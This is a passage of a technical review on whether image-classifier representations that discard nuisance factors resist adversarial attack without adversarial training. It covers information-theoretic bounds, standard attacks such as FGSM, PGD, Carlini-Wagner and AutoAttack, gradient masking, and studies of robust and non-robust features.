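# Whether representations that discard nuisance factors make image classifiers robust to adversarial attack without adversarial training

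## What is a nuisance factor, and how is a classifier's resistance to attack measured?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Between pixels and label, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers, each called a representation of the image. Color and tilt don't change which digit a handwritten 7 is, so a good classifier returns "7" for both a red one tilted slightly to the left and a blue upright one. But someone who knows the network's weights can usually find a change across many pixels, too faint to notice, that makes the same classifier return "2".

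These two facts suggest that if the representation carried the digit's identity and nothing about ink or tilt, it might contain less for the faint pattern to change. The classifier might then resist the pattern without having seen an altered image in training. Several groups have built classifiers on this idea and reported gains. Judging their reports requires a precise definition of what the representation discards, and a way to measure resistance that does not make a classifier look robust only because the attack was weak.

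### Nuisance factors and invariant representations

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define the terms through mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B|A)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, averaged over the data distribution (the population of images and labels from which the training and test sets come). The entropy $H(B)$ is the uncertainty about $B$ before $A$ is known, and $H(B|A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each digit is red or blue, so that the colour has one bit of entropy. A representation that always reveals the colour has one bit of mutual information with it, and a representation that leaves the odds at fifty-fifty has none. If the ten digits are equally common, the label has an entropy of $\log_2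 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for its label, $N$ for some other property and $Z$ for the representation, which is a function of $X$ and may include random noise. Achille and Soatto then say:

- $N$ is a nuisance if it affects the image but tells you nothing about the label: $I(Y;N) = 0$.
- $Z$ is sufficient if it keeps everything the image had to offer about the label: $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$.
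- $Z$ is invariant to $N$ if it tells you nothing about the nuisance: $I(Z;N) = 0$.

Each of the last two conditions is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard. An exact copy of the image is sufficient, and a representation that always equals zero is invariant to everything. For a noise-free representation $f$, invariance to rotation or translation means that $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$ for every rotation or shift $g$. Nuisances can also include variation that has no name or geometric description. Achille and Soatto prove that for any discrete label there is a variable $N$, independent of the label, such that the label and $N$ together determine the image exactly. This $N$ includes camera noise as well as ink colour.

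The strict definition, which requires $I(Y;N) = 0$, is hard to apply to real photographs. If cows mostly stand on grass, the background gives information about the label and so fails this test, even though moving a cow to a beach would leave it a cow. A representation that determines the label must also carry whatever the label reveals about the background, so it cannot be fully invariant to the background. Experiments on such data need a looser definition, in which a nuisance factor is a property that can vary without changing the correct label. They also try to reduce $I(Z;N)$ without requiring it to reach zero. A common method is to penalise $I(Z;N)$ directly. The information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps information about the label and penalises all other information about the input, is less selective.

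### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The faint pattern on the 7 makes it an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the term to work by Szegedy and colleagues around 2014, though researchers had been getting altered e-mails past spam filters since 2004. In the newer work, the change also had to be as small as possible.

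Whether a change to an image is small depends on how it is measured. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fix a distance $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$. For a correctly classified image $x$, a valid image $x'$ is an adversarial example if $d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$ and the classifier's top class for $x'$ differs from the true class of $x$. The two most common distances are $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, so a limit on it allows many tiny changes or a few larger ones.

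With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits in grey). Changes of 0.3 are plainly visible, but the limit is justified on the grounds that the digits stay legible, since each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink. For $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, a common limit is 0.5. A classifier can do well under one of the CIFAR-10 limits and badly under the other, because each allows changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7, while an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 allows one value to move by half its range.

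Turning a red 7 blue changes some colour values by their whole range, far outside any of these limits. Invariance to ink colour and resistance to small perturbations are thus separate properties, and inferring one from the other requires an argument or a measurement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) likewise treats small perturbations and distribution shift, where test images differ in kind from the training images, as separate problems with separate algorithms.

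Robust accuracy is measured as the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the limit. A stronger attack might lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound, but takes much more effort. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey of defences, the proven lower bound is 93.32% and the upper bound from the best attack is 93.96%, a gap of only 0.64 percentage points. Most models have only an upper bound, and the stronger the attack used, the closer that bound is to the true value.

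### How the attacks work

Most attacks need white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose one particular wrong class, but any wrong class counts against robust accuracy.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. Training a network means lowering a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises it:

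$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the true label.

This crude step works because its effects add up across pixels. In a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, it shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any pixel stays at $\varepsilon$. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, weights all of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the score moves by 9.8. Random noise of the same size per pixel would typically move it by only about 0.35, because most of the noise cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error to 99%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, a step of 0.007,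 equivalent to the last bit of an 8-bit pixel, was enough to change a deep network's answer.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

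Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. For $\ell_\infty$, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the limit, then repeats the run from other starting points. These repeated runs are called restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from networks with informative gradients, but many defences make gradients uninformative.

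Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of raising the loss as far as a fixed limit allows, their attack searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong class $t$. In the $\ell_2$ version it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where the logits $z_i$ are the network's raw class scores for the altered image, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The second term falls as class $t$ catches up with its strongest rival, and $\kappa$ sets how decisively it must win (they used zero). The constant $c$ balances closeness against success. Too low and the attack fails; too high and the image changes more than it needs to. So they ran a binary search over $c$, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each, and a change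 of variables kept every pixel in its valid range. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the attack always succeeded, at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.33 for a randomly chosen target class. To turn such distances into robust accuracy, one counts the images for which the smallest change found exceeds the limit.

All three procedures leave choices to the person running them, who is often also the inventor of the defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled to remove those choices, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

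- a version of PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$ and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which compares logits directly, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for the smallest change that flips the label;
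- Square Attack, a random search that submits up to 5,000 altered images and uses only the scores that come back.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points for 13 and by more than thirty for eight. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is definitive.

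### Adversarial training, and the other sense of "adversarial"

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images, averaged over the data distribution $D$. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights on the attacked versions, and repeats with new attacks against the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM, which takes less computation, and given equal weight to clean and attacked images. This cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. PGD training has remained effective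 against later attacks. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model under attack fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% with AutoAttack, a modest drop compared with those of many other defences.

Work on nuisance factors also uses the word "adversarial" in a second sense. In adversarial invariance learning, the adversary is a second network that learns to predict the nuisance factor from the representation $Z$, while the encoder (the part of the network that produces $Z$) learns to make that prediction fail. This process doesn't involve altering images. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses the word in this sense. It drops the second network and directly penalises the mutual information between $Z$ and the nuisance factor, using an upper bound computed with the help of a decoder. The decoder rebuilds the input from $Z$ and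 a separate copy of the factor, so the encoder gains nothing by storing the factor in $Z$. The paper's tests involve credit records, census records and the style of handwritten digits. Although its title could suggest otherwise, the paper contains no attacked images and makes no claim about resistance to them.

Claims of invariance, like claims of robustness, are only as reliable as the opponent used to test them. A second network that fails to recover the factor from $Z$ may just be a poor predictor, so its failure doesn't put an upper bound on how much information about the factor remains. Moyer and colleagues found that some encoders defeated the adversary they were trained with, but a new network trained afterwards easily recovered the factor. On census data, the new network identified a person's recorded gender with about 88% accuracy from the representations of two earlier methods and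 78% from those of Moyer and colleagues' own method. Always guessing the majority would give 67.5%.

### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD go wherever the gradient points. If a model's gradients are zero or misleading, these attacks fail and the model looks robust when it is not. This is gradient masking, and simple arithmetic can cause it. For the cross-entropy loss, with $p_i$ the probability of class $i$, the gradient is

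$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

Suppose the true class's logit is 110 higher than every other class's. Each other class then has a probability of at most $e^{-110}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores these probabilities as zero. The true class gets a probability of exactly 1, both terms of the gradient become zero, and the attack stays at its starting point.

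An image can have a logit gap of 110 and still be close to the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of 1.1 on an image, which leaves the wrong class with a probability of about a quarter. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 raises the gap to 110 but doesn't change its decision on any image, so every earlier adversarial example still fools it.

Defensive distillation did this by accident. The method trains a network with its logits divided by 100 and removes the division at test time. In Carlini and Wagner's replication, the average summed size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The original paper had reported that distillation cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on logits and so avoids the vanishing probabilities, succeeded every time. In a short companion paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial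 Examples* (2016), they got an older attack to succeed 96.4% of the time on MNIST by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes. Rescaling did not help FGSM, and they could not explain why.

The logit-based loss in AutoAttack is unaffected by the scale of the logits, because it divides the lead of the true class by another difference between logits, so any common factor cancels. Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models, one from Mądry and colleagues and the others from groups led by Atzmon, Pang and Xiao, show how much the choice of attack can matter. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of about 0.031.

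| Model | No attack | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, logit-based loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

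On the first model the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point. On the second and third, someone who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported near-perfect resistance, in one case for a model with none at all. (Atzmon's group had not made this mistake: their own paper gives 43.17%.)

Besides large logits, masking can come from an operation with no useful derivative, or from randomness that makes each gradient point in a different direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year and circumvented seven. Randomness matters particularly for invariant representations because many encoders add noise to $Z$ to limit the information it carries. To deal with this randomness, Croce and Hein average the gradient over 20 passes before each step. On nine randomised models, their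 figures were again lower than the published ones, by more than ten points in seven cases.

Four checks have become standard.

- Run the attack with more restarts and more steps. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the first figure was too high. A stable figure proves less, since PGD with a badly chosen step size also levels off.
- Run an attack that needs no gradients. Square Attack has less information than the others, so when it wins clearly, as on Xiao's model, the gradients were probably misleading. The same goes for attacks carried over from another network: the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes FGSM-trained models that resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, and attributes this to masking. On MNIST the sign is less telling, because there Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks even on Mądry and colleagues' model (88.56% against 90.57%).
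- Raise the limit until the attack has to succeed. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot truly exceed 10%. Any higher figure means that the attack is broken.
- Write an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. For a noisy encoder that means at least averaging over the noise, and for a network with inflated logits it means a loss that ignores their scale.

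A model can pass the usual checks for gradient masking and still appear more robust than it is. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen with attacks whose loss has two parts, one lowering the true class's logit and one raising a rival's. If the first part has a much larger gradient, it can steer the attack in one direction when another would have changed the label. The paper's own attack pursues each part separately before combining them. Tested on 17 defences, all built on adversarial training, it lowered the accuracy of six by over two percentage points more than the best single attack tried before. A combined version was stronger than AutoAttack on most of the 17.

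## Why should discarding nuisance information help, and where does the argument fail?

An adversarial pattern, like a change in lighting, alters thousands of pixel values without changing the correct label. If the pattern is just another nuisance, then a representation with no information about nuisances has none about the pattern, and nothing computed from that representation can depend on it. Training a network to discard everything except the label would then make it robust to changes in lighting and to adversarial attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet.

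### One bound for every nuisance

Achille and Soatto give this idea a precise form. For a sufficient representation $Z$, and any nuisance $N$ that affects $Z$ only through the image,

$$I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(X;Y).$$

The right-hand side is the information $Z$ contains about the image minus the information the image contains about the label. It doesn't depend on $N$, so lowering $I(Z;X)$ while keeping $Z$ sufficient lowers the upper bound for all nuisances at once, with no need to list them.

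The proof takes four steps.

1. $Z$ depends on the image alone, so it cannot hold more information about the label and the nuisance together than it holds about the image: $I(Z;Y,N) \le I(Z;X)$.
2. The chain rule splits the left side into $I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N)$, which gives $I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y|N)$.
3. Since $N$ is independent of the label, $H(Y|N) = H(Y)$. Learning $N$ on top of $Z$ can only reduce the uncertainty about $Y$, so $I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z,N) \ge H(Y) - H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y)$.
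4. Sufficiency means that $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$. Putting this into step 2 gives the bound.

If ten classes are equally common and each image determines its label, the label takes 3.32 bits, whereas an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576. A 5-bit code that retains the label can therefore hold at most 1.68 bits about any nuisance. A 3.32-bit code has no room for nuisance information and is equivalent to the class label.

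The bound is also nearly tight. Achille and Soatto prove that some nuisance comes within $H(Y|X)$ of it. This gap is zero when the image determines the label, so any spare information in $Z$ is information about some nuisance. This is the theoretical case for the information bottleneck, which minimises $H(Y|Z) + \beta I(Z;X)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty on each bit that $Z$ keeps about the image. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the minimiser is both sufficient and invariant.

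Some evidence suggests that compression of this kind removes ordinary nuisances. Achille and Soatto trained classifiers on photographs of faces with a related penalty that limits the information in the network's weights, then generated images from the representations. With a stronger penalty, the images kept the original hair colour, sex and expression but had different backgrounds and hairstyles.

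### Average information and worst-case change

Mutual information is an average over the data distribution, but an attacker needs only one image that fools the classifier. Suppose that one image in a thousand contains a certain faint pattern, unrelated to its class, and that $Z$ always reveals whether the pattern is present. This adds only 0.011 bits of mutual information, less than 1% of the 5-bit code's 1.68 spare bits. A classifier built on $Z$ could misclassify every image that contains the pattern and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

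Real adversarial patterns are much rarer than that, since the attacker computes each one for a particular network and image. Most probably never occur in natural data. Two encoders that agree on every image the data distribution can produce have the same $I(Z;X)$, $I(Z;Y)$ and $I(Z;N)$, even if they treat other images differently. One may give an altered 7 the code for a 7 while the other gives it the code for a 2, and the bound holds for both. Even a perfect 3.32-bit code guarantees only that the classifier makes no mistakes on the data distribution.

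Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* that bottleneck losses do not penalise misclassifying a perturbed image close to a training image, so the decision boundary can end up anywhere between the two. They also cite Cemgil and colleagues, who trace the vulnerability of autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it) to the encoder's uncontrolled behaviour away from the training data.

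Mutual information is an average over images, so it can be zero even when changing the nuisance changes each image's code. Suppose half the photographs in every class have dark backgrounds and half have light ones, and a coin toss decides whether to switch each background from dark to light or light to dark. A code that records the final background has no information about the coin, because dark and light are equally likely either way, yet the switch changes the code of every image. Requiring $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$ for each image would rule this out, but that is a stronger condition than $I(Z;N) = 0$.

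### Fragile patterns that predict the label

All of this assumed that the adversarial pattern has nothing to do with the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often does. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to every image:

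$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features alike, because the loss depends only on how well they predict the label.

A feature that predicts the label, such as the grass behind a cow, is a nuisance only in the looser sense. A sufficient representation may have to keep it, which weakens the case for compression. The bound doesn't cover such features, because step 3 of the proof requires the nuisance to be independent of the label.

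To test whether such features matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. They first trained a network adversarially, with perturbations limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until its activations in the robust network's last layer before the class scores were similar to those of $x$. They then gave the altered image the label of $x$. In this "robust dataset", the features used by the robust network still match the labels, while other features come mostly from the random starting image and so predict little. As a control, they made a second dataset the same way but with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on these datasets without adversarial training and tested them on the original test images (figures in percent).

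| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ limit 0.25 | $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Removing features from the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, with no attacked images in the final round of training. PGD with up to 2,500 steps, and an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, lowered the figures by no more than two points. This supports the idea that what a network discards affects how easily it is fooled. However, the method used an adversarially trained network to determine which features to remove, so it still relied on attacked images at an earlier stage. Accuracy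 under attack also remained far below what adversarial training itself achieves.

Another experiment tested the fragile features alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered each image slightly, within an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, so that an ordinary network classified it as another class $t$, and then relabelled it as $t$. To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled. When they chose $t$ at random, a network trained on this set classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When $t$ was always the next class in the list, the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label, but the network still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The faint patterns added by the attack must therefore contain information about the classes that carries over to ordinary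 photographs.

Replies to the paper have narrowed its claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from robust features that leak into the altered images. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about the original classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that fragile but predictive features are enough to make a network vulnerable, even if there are other causes.

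Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind is. They repeated the relabelling experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. For each network under attack, they also trained four more copies from different random starting points, and scored each image by comparing the copies' average output on the clean and attacked versions. A score near 1 means the attack changed the copies' output as much as substituting a clean image of the target class would, so it probably changed features that all the networks use. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a weakness specific to one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

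Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual limit of 8/255. If the measure is right, bugs matter mainly for very small changes, and attacks at the usual limit nearly always use shared, predictive features. The measure depends on whether networks trained from different starting points learn similar features. That is plausible for the convolutional networks tested here, though Crawford and colleagues warn that it may not hold for every architecture and dataset.

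Crawford and colleagues trained a network on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which encourages it to ignore these changes. They attacked it with PGD at a limit of 16/255 and then applied the same random changes to the attacked images. The network still gave the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Among examples built not to transfer to other networks, 85.7% returned to the original image's label. Training for invariance to these nuisances therefore had almost no effect on the main kind of attack.

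Ordinary training on the robust dataset also gave much less protection against larger changes in Crawford and colleagues' experiments. Their network scored 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, since an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows $\ell_2$ changes well beyond the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. Li and colleagues (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features are not enough for a robust model, but Crawford and colleagues think the fragile features come back during training. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on their network scored below 0.1, so bugs explain few of them. When they built another dataset from this network's features, the images looked much more like those of the non-robust dataset. On this account, a network can learn fragile features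 even from carefully filtered images.

Penalising information might even make a network rely more on fragile features. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested face-recognition networks with defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing the training photographs. One defence, MID, penalises the mutual information between the image and an internal representation. Another, BiDO, penalises a different measure of statistical dependence, HSIC. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), no network kept more than 0.4% accuracy, with or without a defence. At a much smaller limit of 0.0005, one network kept 89.9% accuracy without a defence, 77.0% with MID and 84.7% with BiDO.

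The pattern isn't uniform. On a second set of faces, at a limit of 0.0025, MID raised accuracy from 5.0% to 13.9%. Treating this as a test of compression is also a problem, because BiDO with its usual settings had not reduced HSIC when Torp and colleagues measured it directly. The results are therefore evidence against these penalties as people use them, but weaker evidence about representations that really do hold very little information.

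### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small classification problem for which we can calculate what an ideal bottleneck would keep. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $3y/\sqrt{d}$ and variance 1. If $d$ is 10,000, the mean is only $\pm 0.03$ while the standard deviation is 1, so a single weak feature is almost useless.

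However, the average of the weak features predicts the label very well. It has the same mean as each feature but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. Its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Consider two codes, one that records the sign of the average and one that records the strong feature. A yes-or-no code that is wrong with probability $q$ in both directions carries $1 - h(q)$ bits about the label, where $h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. That gives 0.985 bits for the average and 0.714 for the strong feature. Each code holds exactly one bit about the input, so the compression charge is the same for both:

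$$\text{average: } 0.015 + \beta, \qquad \text{strong feature: } 0.286 + \beta.$$

The bottleneck minimises this quantity, which is lower for the average than for the strong feature at every value of $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ therefore doesn't make the bottleneck keep the strong feature. Once $\beta$ passes 0.985, keeping nothing gives a lower value than keeping the average.

An attacker can shift every weak feature by $6/\sqrt{d}$ against the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ the shift is 0.06, which is small compared with the normal spread of each feature. But it moves their mean from $3y/\sqrt{d}$ to $-3y/\sqrt{d}$, and the accuracy of their average, which is the more compact and accurate code in bottleneck terms, drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. A classifier using only the strong feature would still be right 95% of the time, because the same shift does not change that feature's sign.

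The attacker here always pushes the input away from its true label, so the direction of the push reveals the label, a full bit of information. The attack is therefore not a nuisance in the strict sense, which requires independence from the label. Step 3 of the proof fails for any attack that depends on the true class, as most attacks do.

The trade-off isn't specific to bottlenecks. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this problem, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ against such shifts. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, however it was trained. Their MNIST experiment came closer to what invariance researchers hope for. Ordinary training produced a robust linear classifier when it was given only the features that correlated fairly well with the label. Adding weaker features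 raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. However, the features whose removal helped did predict the label, though only weakly.

Korshunova and colleagues trained a bottleneck network on the same problem, with 100 weak features. They thought compression might push it towards the strong feature. The network was more robust than a plain linear classifier, but only when they averaged its predictions over random samples of the encoder's noise. The advantage disappeared when they used the mean of the encoder's output instead. This suggests that the noise made the difference, though they do not explain the result. A trained network may also miss the ideal solution in the other direction. In an even simpler problem, where one robust feature completely determined the label, their bottleneck network still made some use of a fragile one.

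A fair objection to the example is that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class after the shift, so it is debatable whether the true label is still $y$. There is little doubt about the label with photographs, because people can see that the altered picture still shows a cat.

### When the argument would work

Discarding nuisance information makes an attack ineffective if the nuisances include the attack's changes to the image and the encoder gives the same code after every allowed change $\delta$, so that $f(x + \delta) = f(x)$. No useful encoder can satisfy this for every possible image. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other, so an encoder that ignored every step would give all images the same code. A useful encoder can at most be invariant around the images that the data distribution produces, and only if images of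 different classes are far enough apart.

If the training data in the worked example included the attack, all the weak features would shift together by a random amount, which we can take to be uniform between $-6/\sqrt{d}$ and $6/\sqrt{d}$ and independent of the label. The sign of their average would then be right only 75% of the time and carry 0.19 bits, while the strong feature would still carry 0.714 bits, so of these two codes the bottleneck would now select the robust one.

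The training data include the whole range of shifts, which matters because invariance to some shifts doesn't guarantee invariance to the ones in between. If the data included only the two extreme shifts, the average, in units of $1/\sqrt{d}$, would cluster around 9 or $-3$ for one class and around 3 or $-9$ for the other. These clusters barely overlap, so a code could assign each cluster to its class and be right more than 99% of the time. But it would misclassify nearly every unshifted example, because without a shift the first class clusters around 3 and the second around $-3$.

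Adversarial training deals with this by searching for the worst small change to each training image. Tsipras and colleagues describe it as a way to build chosen invariances into a model. But it requires generating attacked images, a step that researchers working on invariant representations hope to avoid.

A smooth encoder may avoid this problem. Suppose a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the image moves the representation by at most $L\varepsilon$, and the representation of a given image lies at least $m$ from the nearest decision boundary. Then no change smaller than $m/L$ can alter the classifier's answer. This guarantee covers every direction of change, including ones that never occur in the data, and does not require training on attacked images. Korshunova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the work on autoencoders, where stronger compression was not enough without a separate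 constraint to keep the encoder smooth.

Robustness requires a wide margin as well as smoothness. In the worked example, shifting every feature by $\varepsilon$ moves both the average of the weak features and the strong feature by $\varepsilon$, so the two are equally smooth. But the average typically lies only $3/\sqrt{d}$ from zero, or 0.03 with 10,000 weak features, while the strong feature lies a full unit away. Making the encoder ignore more cannot widen the margin indefinitely, because at some point the encoder would also ignore changes that alter the true label.

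The kind of smoothness also matters. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. It reduced the number of adversarial bugs, but manipulating the shared, predictive features still took an average $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.013, the same as after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it took 0.051.

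An encoder that is smooth and keeps a wide margin may have to be less accurate. In the worked example, it would have to rely on the strong feature, and accuracy without an attack would fall from 99.87% to 95%. Such a representation discards information about the label, so it isn't sufficient. Achille and Soatto's bound therefore does not apply, because it assumes sufficiency.

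## Do information bottlenecks make classifiers harder to fool?

Nobody can compute the bottleneck objective $H(Y|Z) + \beta I(Z;X)$ exactly for photographs, because both terms depend on the distribution of all possible images, and the training set is only a sample of it. In 2017 Alemi and colleagues replaced each term with an upper bound that a network can minimise by gradient descent. They called the method the variational information bottleneck (VIB), and their first results suggested that it made image classifiers harder to fool. Researchers later reported larger gains from variants of VIB, in one case larger than those from adversarial training.

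### The variational bottleneck

A VIB encoder gives each image a cloud of possible codes instead of a single one. In the MNIST version that Korshunova and colleagues re-ran, a small network turns each digit into 256 means $\mu_k$ and 256 standard deviations $\sigma_k$. It then draws a code by adding noise:

$$z_k = \mu_k(x) + \sigma_k(x)\,\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

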